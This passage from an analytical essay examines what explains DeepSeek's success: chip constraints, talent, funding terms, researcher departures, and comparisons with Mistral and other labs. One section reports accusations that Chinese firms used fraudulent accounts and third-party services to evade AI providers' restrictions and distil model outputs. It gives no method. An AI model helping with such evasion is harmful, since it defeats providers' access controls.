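DeepSeek ran these tests itself, and Alibaba's model did slightly better on a few others, including a set of Chinese exam questions. V3 also needs far more memory to hold its parameters. Still, a company of about 150 people built a stronger model than Alibaba's that needed about a third less computation per token. Alibaba had plenty of graduates and chips, so DeepSeek must have chosen its people better or used them better.

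A shortage of chips may have helped DeepSeek. Zhao and colleagues write that they fitted every design decision to the limits of their hardware. For example, each layer of V3 sends a token to eight of 256 small sub-networks, but these eight can be on at most four servers, which limits the traffic between machines. Liang told the investors that American companies had never learned to economise like this because they didn't have to. But the export controls applied to every Chinese company, and most start-ups had fewer chips than DeepSeek. The shortage therefore explains why Chinese engineers worked on efficiency, but not why DeepSeek's engineers did it best.

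DeepSeek may also have been less short of chips than some rivals. According to ChinaTalk, Liang said the bigger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

American companies have a less flattering explanation, distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In a February 2026 memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work. OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used third-party services to get around its restrictions, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since soon after R1's release, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

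Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these, according to Just Security, which leaves roughly 3 million for DeepSeek and Moonshot together.

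In September the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, issued a joint warning with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The agencies named six Chinese companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy, CyberScoop reported. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies said DeepSeek had run organised campaigns against four families of American models since late 2024. They also pointed out that the widely cited $5.6 million figure leaves out the cost of obtaining data through these campaigns.

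If the accusations are true, distillation may well have improved DeepSeek's later models, and possibly R1. It can't account for MLA, because DeepSeek published MLA in May 2024, before the alleged campaigns began, and because a model's answers don't reveal how it stores keys and values. Distillation also doesn't set DeepSeek apart from its Chinese rivals. Anthropic says that operators linked to Alibaba held about 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in just over six weeks of 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company gained, however, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to China's AI sector.

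### What the talent explanation predicts

If talent is the main reason for DeepSeek's success, its researchers should be better than those at other Chinese companies. The Hoover study can't show whether they are, because it compared DeepSeek's authors with OpenAI's and not with Alibaba's or Moonshot's. LabIndex reports that of 172 researchers who worked on three generations of DeepSeek's models, over 70% were under 30 and over 70% had no doctorate. These figures are much firmer evidence of youth than Liang's description, but they don't show that the researchers were more able than other companies' graduates. Tan notes that Chinese technology companies generally prefer young recruits, though mainly because they can work longer hours. DeepSeek may still have been able to hire the best of them, since Tan also says that it offered higher salaries than ByteDance.

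The talent explanation also implies that DeepSeek should have stayed ahead of other Chinese labs for as long as it kept its people. Most were still there in early 2026, according to LabIndex, but DeepSeek no longer has a clear lead. In the year or so after R1, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot each released three to five updates aimed at programming and agents, while DeepSeek released fewer. This suggests that able researchers are fairly common in China, and that DeepSeek was early in giving them chips and freedom.

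Researchers who change employers offer a more direct test. Several core members left DeepSeek between late 2025 and early 2026, at least one for Tencent. If talent matters most, their new employers' models should improve noticeably even if those companies don't change how they work.

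## Could labs elsewhere reproduce it?

To reproduce DeepSeek's success, a lab would need a large supply of strong graduates, some way to attract and keep them, a funder who doesn't press for revenue, and enough chips. DeepSeek has published most of its methods, so the lab wouldn't have to rediscover them. The researchers who have left DeepSeek give some idea of how much knowledge a few people can take with them.

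### What happened when people left

Four well-known researchers left for other Chinese companies around the turn of 2026. The dates come from PEdaily's *DeepSeek无人创业* (2026).

| Researcher | Work at DeepSeek | New job | Started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo Fuli | Core contributor to V3 | Head of Xiaomi's MiMo laboratory | November 2025 |
| Wang Bingxuan | Core author of the first language model | Tencent's Hunyuan model team | Late 2025 |
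| Ruan Chong | Core researcher | Chief scientist at DeepRoute, a self-driving company | January 2026 |
| Guo Daya | Core researcher on R1 | One of the leaders of agent work at ByteDance's Seed laboratory | April 2026 |

It is hard to tell whether these four people improved their new employers' models. Xiaomi released an open-weight model, MiMo-V2-Flash, in December 2025, only a month after Luo officially started, so the team had probably done most of the work already. But Luo may have been involved earlier. Kevin Xu told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that Xiaomi had just poached a key V3 author to lead its AI division, and this was probably Luo.

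Tencent changed too much else at the same time. It hired about 30 engineers from ByteDance's Seed and merged two of its model units in July 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Seed lost nearly 70 specialists in the year it gained Guo. DeepRoute makes driving systems, so its work isn't comparable to a chatbot's.

The effect of the departures on DeepSeek is easier to judge, and it seems to have been small. V4 came out in April 2026, after at least three of the four had left, and the stronger V4.1 Flash followed in September. DeepSeek released fewer updates than its rivals after R1, but that slow period began well before most of these departures. PEdaily checked the contributor lists on DeepSeek's papers and found that few core researchers had left overall. None of the four appears to have been indispensable, which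 fits Liang's view that the results came from teamwork.

### Keeping everyone else

Liang is nevertheless anxious to keep his staff. On the May 2026 investor call, he said there was only one thing on which he couldn't give way, the stability of the team, according to elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026). If the team stayed together, he was sure he could build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. (An institution that invested in DeepSeek has since confirmed the content of the call, according to 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*.)

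This is an odd priority for someone who calls his staff ordinary and expects shortages of trained people to pass within two or three years. If they were easy to replace, he would have little to fear. Perhaps he means that there are plenty of able graduates but few people who have built several generations of models together. If so, a rival could recruit graduates as good as DeepSeek's and still need years to catch up.

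Liang said the funding had removed much of the risk of losing people. Before June 2026 no outside investor had valued DeepSeek, so employees couldn't tell what their stock options were worth. Meanwhile, shares in its competitor Zhipu, which went public in January, at one point reached more than 25 times their issue price. Rivals also offered high pay. According to 金融界's *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026), Xiaomi hired Luo for about 10 million yuan a year, and ByteDance gave Guo a package worth nearly 100 million yuan.

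PEdaily reports that DeepSeek now has an option plan, with large grants for important and long-serving employees. After a second funding round of more than 100 billion yuan, investors value the company at over 500 billion. At that price, a 0.01% stake would be worth about 50 million yuan. PEdaily has heard of hardly any departures since the first round. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews knew of one core employee who had recently left to start a company.

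The options probably helped, but staff also have fewer places to go. In *AI人才3次大迁徙* (徐, 2026), a headhunter says that demand for specialists in pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, had fallen 30–40% from its peak. ChinaTechNews reports that only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford to do much pre-training. Moonshot has kept its staff too, so low turnover is weak evidence that DeepSeek's relaxed culture keeps people there.

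舒书 (2026) warns in *DeepSeek的悖论* that the options may not hold employees beyond about five years, when employees and investors both become free to sell and could leave together. 舒书 also suggests, without giving evidence for the range, that management without targets suits companies of up to 300 to 500 people. DeepSeek also seems to expect growth to require more structure. Liang expects some parts of the company to become more hierarchical as it grows, while research stays flat, according to the leaked transcript in 虎嗅网's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026). In October DeepSeek combined several teams into a product department.

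A rich company could still try to hire the team away. Recruiters told ChinaTechNews' source that senior DeepSeek researchers no longer find offers below 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) a year competitive. Hiring 18 people at that salary, the number of core contributors to R1, would cost 360 million yuan a year. This is less than 1% of what DeepSeek raised in June, so Tencent or Xiaomi could easily afford it, but most new labs could not.

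### Money without pressure

DeepSeek took outside money without giving up much control. 金融界 reported that every outside investor in the first round, except a state AI fund, had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages. These investors have no votes in DeepSeek. They also can't sell for five years, and Liang keeps about 84% of the economic interest, according to media reports that 舒书 collected.

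Few founders could get such terms. Liang failed to interest investors in 2023 and got patient outside money only after DeepSeek had become famous. A lab starting today would be where Liang was in 2023, and would need a very rich founder, a parent company or a government to fund it.

Liang told investors that the government wouldn't give him "a single cent", according to The Low Down's translation. The state fund put in nearly a billion yuan the following month, though as an investment. DeepSeek also plans to list on Shanghai's STAR Market in 2027, according to 林 (2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*. Public shareholders may be less patient than private investors. Liang thinks selling access to the models could support a listed company even if research stalled.

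### How many chips?

Whether other labs could reproduce DeepSeek's success depends on what they want to copy. The final training run for V3 took about 54 days on 2,048 H800 chips. Many universities, companies and governments outside China could get that many chips, plus several times as many for experiments, and they can buy better ones than DeepSeek could.

Catching up with today's best models would be harder. Liang estimated that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s, not counting research, according to 李 and 温. He said DeepSeek couldn't do it even if it spent all 50 billion yuan from its first funding round. 虎嗅网's summary of the transcript puts DeepSeek's own stock at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips. Software transcribed the recording, so the numbers may contain mistakes, but SemiAnalysis's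 early 2025 estimate for DeepSeek's H800s and H100s was also 20,000.

Switzerland's experience shows that chips alone are not enough even to match V3. In September 2025, the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released Apertus-70B with the national supercomputing centre. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly as many as V3, and used more than twice as many chip-hours on newer chips, partly because Apertus uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token, where V3 uses 37 billion. V3 is still a much stronger model. But the Swiss developers left out data from websites that had objected to its use in training, and they cared more about openness than about beating other models. Apertus is therefore a poor test of whether a Swiss lab could have matched DeepSeek if it had tried.

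The French company Mistral is a good comparison for DeepSeek. Three French researchers founded it in 2023, the same year as DeepSeek. They had studied in France but, unlike DeepSeek's staff, had then worked for leading American companies, one at Google DeepMind and two at Meta. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion, most of it from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, at a valuation of €11.7 billion. It used 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips to train Mistral Large 3, which it released that December.

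Mistral Large 3 follows V3's published design closely. It has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion process each token, both slightly more than in V3. Mistral reported that at release the model ranked sixth among open-weight models on LMArena, a site where users compare anonymous answers. So a well-funded European lab could use DeepSeek's published design to build a similar model about a year later. By then several other labs had moved further ahead, and in December 2026 the leading open-weight model was still Chinese.

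### Countries that train researchers and lose them

Many countries have good universities, but their best graduates often leave. The American think tank MacroPolo traced researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and picked out roughly the top fifth. In 2022, 47% of this group had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and only 28% in China. China's shares had still risen since 2019, from 29% of the first degrees and 11% of the jobs. India did much worse, with only about a fifth of the Indian graduates in MacroPolo's data working in India in 2022.

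These figures are older than DeepSeek, and newer ones mostly cover science and engineering as a whole. In *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, Denis Simon (2026) of the Quincy Institute, an American foreign policy think tank, reports that 83% of the Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates in 2017–19 were still in the United States in 2023. He also gives five-year stay rates of 85–95% for earlier graduates, but that range looks too high because his chart of these rates uses a scale from 76% to 84%.

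On the other hand, departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by about 75% after 2018, and two thirds of those who left went to China. Simon largely blames the China Initiative, the US Justice Department's anti-espionage programme from 2018 to 2022. Of the 77 cases that *MIT Technology Review* counted, only 19 included charges of economic espionage, theft of trade secrets or similar offences. The programme may well have driven people away, but Chinese laboratories and salaries were also improving, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) reports that a growing number of AI researchers are going back.

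DeepSeek's example suggests that a country can build a strong AI lab without waiting for its emigrants to return. Most of DeepSeek's researchers had never left Chinese institutions, so they aren't counted in the stay rates for Chinese students in America. DeepSeek offered them good jobs at home, with access to chips, as soon as they graduated.

Researchers in China can also move among many companies. Baidu launched the first Chinese answer to ChatGPT in March 2023, and the headhunter whom 徐 interviewed estimated that other companies then hired away 70–80% of its pre-training staff. This hurt Baidu, but the people and their experience mostly stayed in China. In a country with only one serious lab, a researcher who wants a better job has to go abroad.

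### What governments should conclude

Zegart and Johnston's summary for policymakers, Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI’s Talent Base* (2025), describes DeepSeek's staff as a challenge that "export controls and computing investments alone cannot fully address". They recommend that the United States compete harder for foreign researchers and improve science education at home. Their wider report, published in September 2026, warns that America's advantages over China in training and keeping scientists are narrowing rapidly.

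Simon would agree about recruiting foreigners, but he thinks skills become an advantage only inside institutions that can turn them into knowledge and products. He recommends "smart openness", which would leave education and basic research open by default and restrict clearly defined areas such as military uses of AI. He fears that broader limits would weaken American laboratories and push China to build up its own. According to his brief, the number of Chinese students in the United States has already fallen from a peak of 372,000 in 2019 to about 266,000.

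Liang's view is further from Zegart and Johnston's. He told investors that there was almost no talent gap between China and the United States, and that any differences people saw came from compute. A researcher with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and so learns less. If he is right, export controls do affect talent, because they slow researchers' training. The history of MLA gives him some support, since its inventors needed months of trials to make it work, but he has an obvious interest in blaming a shortage of chips.

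The job market doesn't fully support Liang's claim that the talent shortage has already eased, either. Specialists with three to five years' experience at DeepSeek, Moonshot or ByteDance's Seed now routinely earn 10 million yuan or more a year, according to ChinaTechNews. Yet the same companies no longer want the middling candidates they hired in 2023. Liang may be right about people with general AI training, but people who have helped build a leading model are still scarce. A new lab can hire the first group right away but would have to train most of the second itself.

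Kevin Xu, the most cautious about drawing lessons, told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek was a "unique example" and that people should hesitate before seeing a larger pattern in it. Few labs could rely on a hedge fund for money, and DeepSeek itself didn't do so for long. Xu thought it could keep its structure for at least another year or two, and it took outside money about sixteen months after he said this.

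Xu also thinks experience matters much less in AI than in chip manufacturing, which is more encouraging for newcomers. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC hired Liang Mong-song, a veteran of the industry leaders TSMC and Samsung, to help it catch up because he already knew how to do what it wanted to do. In AI, the leaders are only months ahead and nobody knows exactly what will work next. A country such as India would therefore not need to bring home its most famous emigrants. DeepSeek had only about 150 employees when it released R1, and most countries with good universities could find that many able graduates who would rather stay. Keeping them after a first success would be harder, because foreign companies would start offering them millions.
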